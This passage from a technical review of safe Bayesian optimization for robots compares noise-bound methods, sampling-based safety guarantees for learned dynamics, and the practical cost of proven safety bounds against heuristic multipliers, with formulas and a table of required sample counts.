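The standard formula for β also assumes that the noise has thin tails and the same limit everywhere. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) drops both assumptions. Its algorithm draws random values from a noise model and uses the largest as the noise bound for the current trial. With one safety function and the paper's choice of confidence levels, this takes 71 draws for the first trial and 135 for the thirtieth. The multiplier β is then B plus a term that grows with the combined size of the noise bounds.

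They tested the method with noise that had heavy tails and varied with the setting. It ran no unsafe trials, while exploration with the standard bound did. The comparison favored the new method, however, because they gave the standard bound a noise limit of only 0.00001, far below the actual noise over most of the range. In a simulated robot arm with two tuning parameters, the new method ran 200 trials without violating the constraint.

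The engineer now has to supply a noise distribution to draw from and must still know the norm. Heavy-tailed noise is a problem for some sensors, but solving it doesn't reduce the larger uncertainty in B.

### Learning the dynamics

All these methods model safety directly as a function of the setting or state. Another approach models the dynamics, meaning how the next state depends on the current state and action, and uses that model to predict whether a whole run will be safe. This approach needs fewer failures because ordinary safe steps already show how the system moves.

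Safety is hard to guarantee because prediction errors accumulate over a run. In the continuous spaceship example, near s = 0.5, a small error in the predicted position grows by a factor of about 1.9 per second. An error of 0.02 becomes 0.14 after three seconds, so a ship that appears safe can be past the point of no return. A guarantee must hold for every dynamics function inside the confidence bounds, and finding the worst one is generally intractable. Vignola and colleagues explain that existing methods therefore rely on approximations, which can lose the guarantee or make the controller too cautious.

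Their own method replaces the worst case with a finite number of samples. It draws M complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process, simulates a controller in each, and accepts the controller only if it meets the safety limit in all of them, with a margin. If M is large enough, at least one sample is probably close to the true dynamics, so a controller that is safe in every sample is also safe on the real system. For a failure probability δ, the required number is

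M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q), with q = exp(−D(B²/2 + φ))

D is the number of state variables, B is again a norm bound, and φ is a positive number that grows as the sample has to be closer to the truth. With φ set to zero, which is the most favourable case, and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers:

| State variables | B | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 269 |
| 1 | 5 | about 800,000 |
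| 4 | 3 | about 200 million |

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can require many samples, but they found that far fewer were enough in practice. They report safe exploration in simulation and on a real robot, and a version with neural networks for larger problems. But the theorem doesn't apply to a run with fewer samples than the formula requires, so the run's safety rests on experience, as it does for SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2.

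The method also needs a starting controller that is safe for every dynamics function the prior allows. The prior can come from a simulator, but then B has to cover the gap between the simulator and the real system. "Safe" here means that the expected cost per episode stays below a limit. If a crash has a cost of 1 and any other outcome has a cost of 0, a limit of 0.05 permits a crash in one episode out of 20. A machine that cannot survive a crash needs a limit close to zero, which makes it harder to find a suitable starting controller.

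### What a guarantee costs

In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, the proven bound with the correct norm prevented an unsafe trial in about 4% of runs compared with a multiplier of 2, but stopped another 28% from starting. By a rough calculation, the bound is worth using if a crash is more than about seven times as bad as a run that never starts. It is probably not worth using for a small legged robot that can get up and try again. Heim and colleagues had no guarantee and accepted failures in 8% of steps. The bound is easily worth using for a full-scale humanoid that one fall can destroy.

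However, the calculation assumes the engineer knows the correct norm. An engineer who guesses too low gives up some exploration and can still have a 13% chance of an unsafe trial. Tokmak and colleagues use an estimated norm and obtain an 89% guarantee, which is also lower than the 96% of runs that stayed safe on average with the unproven multiplier, although their algorithm was safer in its own tests than the guarantee required.

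Of these assumptions, a known limit on slope hinders exploration the least. In the same experiments, almost no runs failed to start under this assumption, and final performance was the best of all. An engineer who can derive such a limit from physics or a good simulation has little reason to rely on a bound on the norm. If the system may have a jump, neither assumption holds, and the engineer needs another form of protection, such as a harness that catches the robot when it falls.
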